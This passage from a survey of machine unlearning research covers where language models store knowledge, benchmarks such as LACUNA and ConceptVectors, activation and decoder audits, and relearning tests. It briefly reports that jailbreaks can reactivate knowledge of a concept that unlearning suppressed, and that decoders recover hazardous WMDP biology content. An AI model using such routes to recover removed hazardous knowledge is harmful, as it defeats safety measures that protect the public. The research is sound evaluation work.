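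Chang and colleagues then tried the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Because they didn't know where this text was stored, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy the model lost in reciting the target text and other memorised texts. The table gives the results for Pythia 2.8B. For the first two columns, each method could select only as many neurons as the team had trained.

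| Method | Neurons found when 1% were trained | Neurons found when 0.1% were trained | Accuracy lost on the target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
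| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method did far better than chance, but even the best missed more than half of the neurons. When Hard Concrete was allowed to select five times as many neurons, its score rose to 72% in the first test and 87% in the second. Chang and colleagues think Slimming and Hard Concrete succeeded because they assess many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately.

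Some of the vectors that the methods missed may not have contributed to the memory, even though the team trained them, in which case missing them was not an error. This is less likely when there are fewer vectors available to store the sentence, which may be why all five methods scored higher when the team trained only 0.1%.

The memorised texts also suggest that natural storage overlaps more and is more spread out than planted storage. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged the recall of other addresses. The experiment can't show whether the method failed to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for several related texts. Switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers usually removed more of the target text than switching off the same number in a single layer.

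### LACUNA

Chang and colleagues tested methods that only identify where knowledge is stored. *LACUNA*, released in July 2026, tests whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the knowledge they are supposed to remove.

The researchers used 1,200 profiles of synthetic people, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. The researchers then continued training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of profile text, questions about the profiles, and ordinary text. Text and questions about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's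 group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful. Even with 5%, they memorised fewer details than models trained without masks. The team therefore kept only the details that a model could reproduce once it had learned to answer questions through adapters trained in its last two blocks. Three groups supplied the details to forget and three supplied those to retain.

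The measure of success is localisation precision, the AUROC for distinguishing weights in the forget groups' masks from all other weights by their signs of unlearning. Chance is again 0.5. The team tried several signs, including how far a weight moved and whether it moved back towards its value before the knowledge was planted, and reported whichever gave each method its highest score.

They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex, SimNPO and OracleGrad. OracleGrad is given the true mask of the forget groups and uses gradient difference to change only the weights in that mask. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The first two numeric columns give the share of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

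| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the correct answers it targeted and preserved those meant to be kept, but its changes were barely concentrated in the weights where the knowledge was planted. Precision was almost the same for the other kinds of detail and for the 7B model, at 0.512 to 0.516 for SimNPO and 0.910 to 0.915 for OracleGrad. A method can therefore do well on questions while making changes almost unrelated to where the model learned the answers.

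AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is weak evidence of whether it edits sensible layers, because the planted weights are scattered evenly through the eligible matrices. A method that selects a whole layer captures the same proportion of planted weights whichever layer it selects. The team also measured precision within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, and it was no higher. To score well, either method would have had to select individual weights within a matrix, not just the right layer or module.

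OracleGrad's high precision is also partly built in, because its score is computed from the same mask that determines which weights it may change. Even an update that moved the masked weights in useless directions could score highly, so evidence for OracleGrad has to come from its effects on the model's answers. The score is below 1 presumably because some masked weights did not move. If 83% of them moved and the other 17% tied with the unchanged weights outside the mask, the score would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

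To test how durable those effects were, the team fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other memorised people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then questioned it on 100 forgotten profiles, making 200 attempts, and counted the profiles for which it revealed the detail at least once. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked email addresses for large parts of the forget set. Those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

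That ranking did not hold for every kind of detail. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the test equally well, despite the large gap in their precision. Their leaks involved nearly the same people, and exactly the same people for driver's licences in one comparison, so some details may be harder to remove. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, even though its precision was 0.500. In these cases, a method could pass the test without changing the planted weights specifically. The test may also have been too weak to expose what remained, particularly in the 7B model, which leaked less than the 1B model with every method.

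SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model came with a drop of 25 to 31 points in MMLU score, compared with at most 1.5 points for OracleGrad. A model with that much general damage might fail to reveal a phone number for reasons unrelated to erasure. Knowing the mask thus went along with much less collateral damage, even where leakage was not visibly lower.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad and SimNPO use different objectives and SimNPO can change many more weights. Measuring what the true mask contributes would also require running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size, which none of the four methods does. Lee and colleagues included such a control and found no reliable difference, but they did not test relearning.

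### When the place of storage is the wrong place to intervene

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (September 2026) treats where a fact is stored and which weights to update as separate questions. Its team taught synthetic facts to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, training some into the model's own weights and others into a low-rank adapter. The paper calls the model's own weights the backbone.

A localisation score then identified the route each fact had taken with an AUROC of 0.981, without using any information about later unlearning results. Its direction was also correct for 17 of 18 pairs.

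Next, the researchers unlearned 36 facts with NPO, once by updating the adapter and once by updating the backbone. Both runs used the same data, number of steps and random seeds, and could change about six million numbers. The team scored each result as

J = gain in forgetting − damage to other abilities

Updating the adapter gave the higher score for 35 of the 36 facts. Intervening where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36, or 47%.

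The outcomes were not random, although this figure is close to what chance would produce. If each of the 18 pairs contained one fact of each kind, the adapter held 18 of the 36 facts. The 17 agreements would then be all but one of the adapter facts, and the backbone would not have been the better choice for any of the facts stored in it. On that reading, the adapter was the better place to run NPO, almost regardless of where a fact was stored.

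One possible reason is that an adapter can change more weights than direct backbone training does with the same number of trainable parameters. An adapter multiplies two thin matrices, so changing a few of its numbers can shift an entire weight matrix, while changing backbone weights individually alters only those weights. The result may therefore reflect the kind of update as much as its location.

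The team proposes choosing weights by what the planned update would do to them. For each group of weights, they estimate how a small unlearning step would affect forgetting, retained knowledge and unrelated behaviour:

score = (predicted forgetting − largest predicted damage) / (unspecific change + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These estimates require only gradients from the original model, not a full unlearning run for every candidate. A second procedure sometimes revises the selection late in training, though it added little in most runs.

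On data derived from TOFU, the full method outscored ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. But random selection came within 0.005 of it under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO, while selection by a storage score trailed it by 0.033 and 0.162. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, choosing weights at random worked better than choosing them by their link to storage.

The researchers also tested the ten selection methods on the 7B model from *LACUNA*. Random selection was one of the two worst methods under both objectives. The best choice depended strongly on the objective. The Projected Causal method, for example, ranked first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO.

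These differences are unlikely to mean that some methods located the planted weights better than others. The methods chose whole columns of an MLP layer's second matrix. Each column contains thousands of weights, and *LACUNA* scatters its masks at random, so every column holds nearly the same proportion of planted weights. Some columns must therefore have been better places to intervene for other reasons, such as how strongly they affect the model's answers or how much other knowledge depends on them.

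### Reconciling the planted experiments

*LACUNA* appears to show that knowing the storage site helps, while *Storage Is Not Strategy* appears to show that it doesn't. The two experiments differ in where the knowledge was planted, what was compared and when the result was measured. Lee and colleagues' experiment differs from both.

| Study | Where the knowledge went | What the main comparison varied | Outcome |
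|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A random 10% of value vectors | Planted or other vectors, with the same objective | Answers and closeness to a retrained reference |
| *LACUNA* | A random 5% of eligible weights per group | Complete unlearning methods, one of which knew the mask | Answers, precision, and leakage after further tuning |
| *Storage Is Not Strategy* | The backbone or an adapter | Backbone or adapter, with NPO in both cases | Forgetting minus damage |

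*Storage Is Not Strategy* and Lee and colleagues' experiment both support the conclusion that the place where knowledge is stored is not necessarily the best place to stop a model from giving an answer. In the two-weight model above, changing either a or b can bring the output back to 2. If a is easier to change without harming other outputs, a method that maximises forgetting minus damage should select a.

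Neither experiment shows that such a change erases anything. NPO updated only the adapter to suppress a fact stored in the backbone, so the backbone weights stayed as they were after learning the fact. A score for forgetting minus damage doesn't measure whether the fact would return, and the researchers propose stronger attacks on forgetting as future work.

*LACUNA* tests whether knowledge resurfaces, and its results for email addresses fit the idea that changing the planted weights makes forgetting more durable. But OracleGrad also differed from the other methods in other ways, and it showed no such advantage over SimNPO for numerical details. The results therefore support only a weaker claim, that someone who knows the right weights can remove email addresses with a simple objective, little damage, and fewer leaks than three existing methods.

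All of these experiments also store knowledge in artificially chosen weights. In an ordinary model, related facts may share neurons, and training may favour certain layers, as the work on recall suggests. A random mask ignores both tendencies. In *LACUNA*, models memorised about as well with masks made of complete neurons and attention heads as with random masks. This suggests that a transformer can learn facts in many arrangements of weights, but not that training would scatter them if it could change every weight.

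A mask also omits some of the weights a planted fact depends on, because it records only those that training on the profiles could change. To answer a question, the model must still process the person's name and bring the detail to the end of the prompt, which also involves weights outside the mask. An unlearning method that interrupts any of these steps could score poorly for precision, even if its developer deliberately targeted the mechanism that recalls facts.

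*LACUNA* accepts that precise localisation may not always be possible, because ordinary models may not store memories in confined places. For sensitive training data, it suggests confining memorisation to chosen weights from the start, as Shilov and colleagues did when they trained their model so that its knowledge of biology could be deleted.

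## Looking inside models after unlearning

An auditor who receives an unlearned model usually doesn't know which weights held the forgotten knowledge, but can still compare the model's weights and activations with those of another model. A comparison with the original model, from before unlearning, shows how much has changed. To judge whether the change amounts to forgetting, the auditor needs a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten, and many audits don't have one.

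### Restoring parts of the original model

Patil, Hase and Bansal carried out one of the first such audits in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2024). They applied the logit lens to models after edits meant to delete facts and could still read the facts in intermediate layers, as Lee, Kim and Jo describe in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026).

Such a readout doesn't show which parts of the model the training changed. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) investigated this by putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one. They chose ten well-known concepts for each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They trained the models to unlearn these concepts with gradient difference and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one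 answer over another.

Unlearning could change the coefficients that weight an MLP layer's value vectors, the value vectors themselves, or the information that attention passes on. The researchers restored each of these separately, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's token scores over 30 tokens of each answer.

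| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong, Zou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't change the content of the value vectors, only how the model uses it. The result for value vectors is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose a vector of strength 3 has a coefficient of 2, so it contributes 6. If unlearning reduces the strength to 1 and the coefficient to 0, restoring the strength alone gives 0 × 3 = 0, so recovery is zero even though the value vector changed a great deal. The last row of the table is better evidence, because there the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original scores.

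But the restored coefficients and attention outputs came from the original model, which had already computed much of the answer by the last layers. A model that had never learned about the concept might produce similar scores if given these values. The team had no such model for comparison, because LLaMA and OLMo had learned the concepts in pretraining. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of where unlearning acted than of how much knowledge was left.

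The same team also measured the side effects of four unlearning methods. As the answers about the target concepts moved further from the originals, the answers to unrelated questions did too. This is the expected result if unlearning mainly adjusts late layers that the model uses for every topic.

### Vectors that hold a concept

A more direct way to check the value vectors is to identify the ones that carry a concept and see whether unlearning changes them. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built a benchmark for this called ConceptVectors, using the same two models. Each has 352,256 value vectors. The preprint, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), describes how they narrowed these down:

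1. Project every vector onto the vocabulary and discard 30% in each layer, based on the average token score.
2. Have GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector express a single concept.
3. Review the highest-rated vectors by hand and keep those with a specific concept. The team used only middle and upper layers, because vectors in early layers tended to express grammar or very general topics.
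4. Add random noise to each vector, then ask the model about its concept and about five others. Keep the vector only if the answers about its own concept change substantially and the other answers stay similar.

The noise test eliminated 19% of the 130 candidates in LLaMA and 27% of the 245 in OLMo, which left 285 vectors. The top tokens of one vector in LLaMA's layer 20 include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

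Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from producing information about a concept but barely changed the concept's vector. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, could then increase the vector's coefficient and bring the information back. When Hong, Yu and colleagues damaged the vector itself, the models lost their knowledge of the concept and jailbreaks succeeded less often.

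The noise test selects only vectors that change the answers when damaged, which partly guarantees that damaging them will work. The benchmark also leaves out concepts without a clear vector of their own, so it doesn't measure how common such vectors are. The search may have missed some of a concept's vectors, and a method that erased the listed one could leave the others in place.

These limits don't affect the finding that fine-tuning left the known vectors almost intact. The researchers did not compare the vectors with those of a retrained reference model, but this matters less here than in most audits, because a model never trained on text about Harry Potter would be unlikely to have a vector that promotes "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" together.

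### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo's Unlearning Depth Score, published in May 2026, measures activations on a scale that incorporates the retrained reference. It compares the unlearned model with that reference and with the full model, which was trained on all the data. *TULIP* had copied hidden states from a model that could give the answer into one that couldn't. The Unlearning Depth Score does the opposite, replacing states in the full model and measuring how much worse it then predicts the answer.

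The procedure considers only the informative words of an answer, such as a name or a book title, because a model can predict the rest from grammar. It feeds in the correct answer up to each of these tokens. At layer ℓ, it then replaces the full model's hidden states at the positions where the model predicts them:

D_ref(ℓ) = average of [log p_full − log p after inserting the reference's states]

D_unl(ℓ) = average of [log p_full − log p after inserting the unlearned model's states]

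If D_ref is large, the full model's states at that layer contain something about the answer that the reference's states lack. Layers where D_ref is 0.05 or less don't count. For the others, the procedure calculates

ratio(ℓ) = D_unl(ℓ) / D_ref(ℓ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

score = sum of D_ref(ℓ) · ratio(ℓ) / sum of D_ref(ℓ)

A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's states work as well as the full model's own. A score of 1 means that they do at least as much damage as the reference's. For example, suppose two layers count:

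| Layer | Drop with the reference's states | Drop with the unlearned model's states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The score is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.9) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 1.4 / 3 ≈ 0.47. A simple average of the ratios would be 0.575, but layer 10 has twice the weight because its states contain more of the missing knowledge.

The swap changes only the positions that predict the answer. Swapping an early layer therefore does little harm, because the full model's attention can still retrieve the fact from the subject's name in later layers. Early layers usually fall below the threshold, so the score mostly covers layers where the answer has already reached the end of the prompt. It does not directly measure the earlier lookup at the subject.

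For the same reason, a high score doesn't prove that the weights have lost the fact. A method such as RMU, which scrambles activations, can stop the answer from reaching the end of the prompt while leaving the lookup weights intact. Because the ratio is capped, it also doesn't show when unlearning distorts the states more than never learning the fact would.

To check the scale, Lee, Kim and Jo scored models trained on part of TOFU's forget set. For the smallest of three Llama models, a version trained without 10% of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. The reference scored exactly 1, but the formula guarantees this.

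### Twenty metrics compared

Lee, Kim and Jo then compared their score with 19 other metrics on Llama 3.2 1B. They trained 30 models on data that included TOFU's forget set and 30 on data without it, and measured how well each metric separated the two groups.

| Metric | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Effect of swapping hidden states | 0.971 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for true over false answers | 0.947 |
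| Logit lens | Answer readable in intermediate layers | 0.927 |
| Fisher information | Sensitivity of the weights to the forget data | 0.712 |
| Centred kernel alignment | Similarity of two models' representations | 0.648 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models represent the similarities between the same inputs. Unlearning can change these similarities without removing a fact, which may explain the low CKA score.

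None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning. The comparison shows that the score can distinguish ordinary models that learned the facts from those that didn't. An auditor has the harder task of recognising a model that still has the facts but no longer states them. The truth ratio uses only outputs, so it would presumably do much worse on that task than its 0.947 suggests.

The team used 150 unlearned models, from eight methods, to test how stable the metrics are. They stored each model's weights at lower precision or trained it briefly on the forget set, then checked whether the metric changed more than it should. On a combined stability measure, the new score reached 0.932, the logit lens 0.879 and the truth ratio 0.379. A stable metric can still be wrong, but an auditor can hardly rely on one that changes when someone compresses the model.

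One example shows how the score and the logit lens can disagree. The researchers used DPO to train a model to say "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, then looked for the answer "historical fiction" in its hidden states. Both methods give a ratio for each layer, where 1 means the answer is as absent as it is in the reference.

| Layer | Ratio by the logit lens | Ratio by swapping states |
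|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 (last) | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Overall, the logit lens gave 0.801 and the swap 0.209. Training had apparently moved the answer to a direction that the full model's remaining layers can decode but the output matrix can't. The low ratio at the last layer also shows that the unlearned model had mainly learned to begin with a refusal. When given the start of the answer, it still assigned the correct words far more probability than the reference did.

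The depth also varied with the kind of question. In another model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while questions about names, titles and other details all stayed below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts the answer "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a book title, so training the model to say it when asked for a title changes less inside the model.

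They propose 0.77 as the cut-off for calling a model erased, because it best separates the 60 models. They picked the best settings for each of the eight unlearning methods without using the new score. Only two of the resulting eight models passed. NPO (0.619), RMU (0.667) and SimNPO (0.739) fell short.

Without a retrained reference, an auditor can still insert the unlearned model's states into the original model and average the drops. This ranked the 150 models almost the same as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. An auditor can use the average drop to tell which of two models had more removed, but not whether enough was removed from either.

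### Decoding text from hidden states

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a newly trained decoder to read the hidden states, where the depth score uses the original model. The paper first gives a theorem on why outputs can hide what the states contain. It writes the last hidden state as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ) · v + ξ

Here S is the sensitive content, v is a direction, and μ_S is the average position along v for that content. The variable ζ is random variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. The output matrix ignores v if moving along it raises or lowers every token's score equally, because softmax cancels a shift that all tokens share. Let ε be the largest departure from such a common shift. The theorem then states

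I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Z is the next token, C is the text so far, τ² is the variance of ζ, and N measures how widely the values of μ_S spread. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about S beyond what the text so far does, but the lower bound on what the hidden state reveals about S stays the same.

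The proof assumes that ζ follows a normal distribution and that ζ and ξ are independent of both C and S. But a transformer normally computes the same hidden state for the same text, so C and S together determine ζ, and ζ cannot vary independently of them. Strictly, the theorem describes a network with random noise in its hidden states. The theorem also requires μ_S to vary continuously. If S can only be one of a list of cities, N is zero and the lower bound on the information is only zero.

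The general point does not depend on the theorem, since the toy model with a readout of (0, 0) also hides an intact state. But neither the theorem nor the toy model shows that real unlearning methods work this way.

The researchers trained a decoder for each layer of each unlearned model. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output matrix and learns to generate the forgotten answers from that layer's states. They trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. They used TOFU, the biology part of WMDP, and MUSE, a benchmark whose tasks include forgetting news articles. With nearly every method, the decoders recovered more of the forgotten answers than the models gave in their own output.

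The RMU model scored 31.2% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, compared with 42.5% for NPO, and a lower score suggests that more hazardous knowledge was removed. Earlier linear probes had also found little of this knowledge in the RMU model's hidden states. But the generative decoder recovered substantially more hazardous content from the model than its multiple-choice score suggested. A linear probe that chooses among a few options can therefore miss content that a decoder can recover as text.

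The paper reports no decoder results for a model retrained without the forget set, so some of what the decoders recovered may not be left over from that set. One example is the question of what year the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three methods gave wrong years, but a decoder at layer 28 produced the right one, 2005, for all three. The couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the forgotten article could also make a good guess.

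TOFU has a different problem. The researchers split its data into training and test sets by question rather than by author, so a decoder can learn about an author from the training questions and use this on the test questions. Holding out whole authors would be a stricter test, as with the probes for landmarks.

The researchers also developed an unlearning method, PARS, that trains decoders at several layers while changing the model to make those decoders fail. On TOFU, 13.0% of the model's answers after PARS still matched the forgotten ones in meaning, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 26.7% for the original model. The advantage over NPO nearly disappeared when the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, with leakage scores of 73.7 for PARS and 75.9 for NPO.

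PARS also scored −104.6 on a membership inference test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data. The original model and all the other methods scored between −1.8 and −6.3. The researchers treat lower as better, but a model that had never seen the text might well score close to the others. In that case, PARS would have made the forgotten text abnormally unlikely.

### Recognising a class that the model never saw

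Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did measure a retrained reference in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, and it changes how to interpret their other results. They made image classifiers forget whole classes, such as aeroplanes. They then froze each network up to its last layer and trained a linear probe on images from all classes, including the forgotten ones.

The table shows how often the probe recognised images of the forgotten classes. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small images with 10, 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The five methods listed below the reference reduced the classifiers' own accuracy on images of the forgotten classes to 15% or less, and usually to about zero.

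| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
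| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 61.1% |

The reference network was trained without any images of the forgotten class, yet the probe recognised 77% of that class's images on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100. A network that learns to distinguish birds, ships and lorries develops features for wings, metal and sky, and a probe can combine these to recognise aeroplanes. High probe accuracy after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the network has kept anything from the forgotten images.

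When the networks forgot one class of CIFAR-100, every method scored below the reference, so the probe found no evidence of leftover knowledge. On CIFAR-10, random labels, SalUn and UNSIR scored above the reference, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB scored below it. The clearest evidence of leftover knowledge comes from Tiny ImageNet, where the methods scored between 55% and 61%, compared with 30% for the reference.

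Gao and colleagues also explain how a classifier can lose a class while its features stay almost the same. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around an average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as that average. After unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still matched their averages, but the weights for the forgotten class no longer did. The team produced nearly the same forgetting by training only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, so accuracy on the forgotten class doesn't show whether the features have changed.

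To prevent this shortcut, Gao and colleagues tied each class's weights to its average features during unlearning. With this change, UNSIR's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 31.2%, far below the reference. They count this as an advantage. But if the goal is to match a model that never saw the class, the drop is too large, because the network has lost general features that the reference has. The method also made forgetting harder. With random labels, the modified classifier's own output was still correct for 80.7% of the supposedly forgotten CIFAR-10 images.

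### Small differences from a retrained model

Comparing a model's hidden states directly with those of a reference avoids the need for a probe, but small differences are hard to interpret. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, made such a comparison with small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, including incomes and medical records. For each record, they calculated the cosine similarity between the unlearned model's last hidden layer and the reference's. Their main measure is

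M₂ = mean similarity of forgotten records − median similarity of retained records

A negative value means the two models differ more on forgotten records than on retained ones. The coordinates of a hidden layer are arbitrary, so the original model and the reference model had to start training from the same random weights.

They tested four unlearning methods, each on 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. All four passed the usual output tests. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations and statistically significant in 10 of them. The gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047 on a scale where identical directions score 1.

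The negative gaps also depended on choices in the analysis. Cosma and Finke report that in a simpler test, all 12 results were significant when they used the median for retained records. When they used the mean instead, only three were significant and five changed sign. When they trained the networks on small batches of data, as most people do, three of the four methods had positive gaps. The negative gaps are therefore weak evidence that forgotten records leave a trace, even though this study had the right reference.

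A second measure, M₄, needs no reference. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record, then ranks that similarity among those between retained records and their own nearest neighbours. Cosma and Finke expect an average rank of 0.50 if a record has left no trace, and treat higher values as a sign of memorisation.

Their own reference models cast doubt on that expectation. On a breast cancer dataset, M₄ was about 0.60 after unlearning, but it was similar in models that had never seen the records. The deviation came from the shape of the data.

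The same doubt applies to their most striking result, on photographs of faces. They trained a network to classify gender, then applied unlearning to every picture of certain people. Before unlearning, M₄ was 0.94 when those people made up 1% of the data. After gradient ascent or ordinary fine-tuning on the retained pictures, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three forget-set sizes. Cosma and Finke interpret this as lasting memory of individual people. That would follow if a network never trained on pictures of those people scored about 0.50, but the tabular results show that it might not.

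### The target and its neighbours

An audit can also examine how unlearning affects other knowledge. Removing knowledge of dangerous viruses should leave knowledge of ordinary virology intact, but many evaluations measure side effects only on unrelated text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore uses three sets of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should retain, and generic text from Wikipedia.

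For each set, they measure how sensitive the prediction error L is to every weight θᵢ, before and after unlearning:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%

The adjacency gap is the shift on the forget set minus the shift on the adjacent text. A positive gap means unlearning affected its target more than the adjacent knowledge. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, along with the relative drop in accuracy on questions about the target and about adjacent topics.

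| Method | Shift, forget | Shift, adjacent | Shift, generic | Accuracy drop, forget | Accuracy drop, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Ataee and Triantafillou sort such results into four classes. Obliviate is a "no-op" because it changed almost nothing. Gradient ascent is "globally destructive" because it changed generic text most. RMU is the only one of 12 methods classed as "partially localised", and even its gap was only about one percentage point. NPO and DPO are "collateral dominant" because they affected adjacent text more than the target, which a test on generic text alone would not have shown.

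The classes describe one run rather than a method in general. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr 7B.

The shifts often don't match the accuracy drops. DPO had by far the largest shift on adjacent text, but accuracy there fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, the adjacency gap and the corresponding gap in accuracy were essentially uncorrelated. The shift may reveal damage that the questions don't detect, or it may measure something that hardly matters for answering them. DPO raised the model's perplexity by a factor of about 10³¹ on the forget text and about 10²⁸ on the adjacent text. When a model predicts text that badly, its gradients on the text change even if the stored knowledge doesn't.

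Ataee and Triantafillou compare each unlearned model with the original, but they do not claim that a shift proves removal, since it could also mean that the model suppresses the knowledge or reaches it by another route. When they briefly retrained 11 of the unlearned models, those with larger shifts on the forget set tended to regain more of the lost accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). If a large shift indicated erasure, one would expect those models to regain less.

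A small shift is also ambiguous. On TOFU, most methods produced shifts near zero, which could mean the methods failed or that removing a few invented authors requires very little change. The shift between the original model and a retrained reference would show how large a change to expect.

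## Fine-tuning as a test of whether knowledge is gone

Readings of activations can miss knowledge that an unlearned model still stores but no longer uses on the auditor's prompts. To test for such knowledge, an auditor can briefly fine-tune the model and check whether forgotten facts outside the new training data come back, as Guo and colleagues did with edited facts about athletes.

The toy model with the changed readout shows why this is evidence about weights. Suppose its lookup matrix also maps a second landmark, Pike Place Market, to the hidden state (2, 0). Setting the readout to (0, 0) then suppresses "Seattle" for both landmarks. Training the model only on the location of Pike Place Market can restore the readout, which brings back "Seattle" for the Space Needle too. The training text never mentioned the Space Needle, so its link to Seattle must still have been in the lookup matrix.

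But a model with no knowledge of the Space Needle might also answer "Seattle" after this training, because it had learned to give that answer for landmarks. The inference is valid only if the training facts don't help the model guess the held-out ones.

### Splitting the forgotten facts in two

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test on facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. They define removal by asking what would have happened if the answer had been different. Had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

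I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information. They estimate whether this holds in three steps:

1. Split the facts at random into a training part T and a held-out part V.
2. Unlearn both parts.
3. Fine-tune the model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

The test was run mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions, and random birth years for people with invented names. For MMLU, retraining used some subject areas and evaluation used another. The WMDP set excluded questions that overlapped or relied on a shared skill, which left 785 of 3,260. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and evaluation used multiple-choice questions, because a removed fact should be missing in every format.

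Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, and tried the same range of learning rates for each. Their measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Training on wrong answers had lowered accuracy less than the other two methods, so its high rate partly reflects weak unlearning. On the event years, retraining restored high accuracy even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

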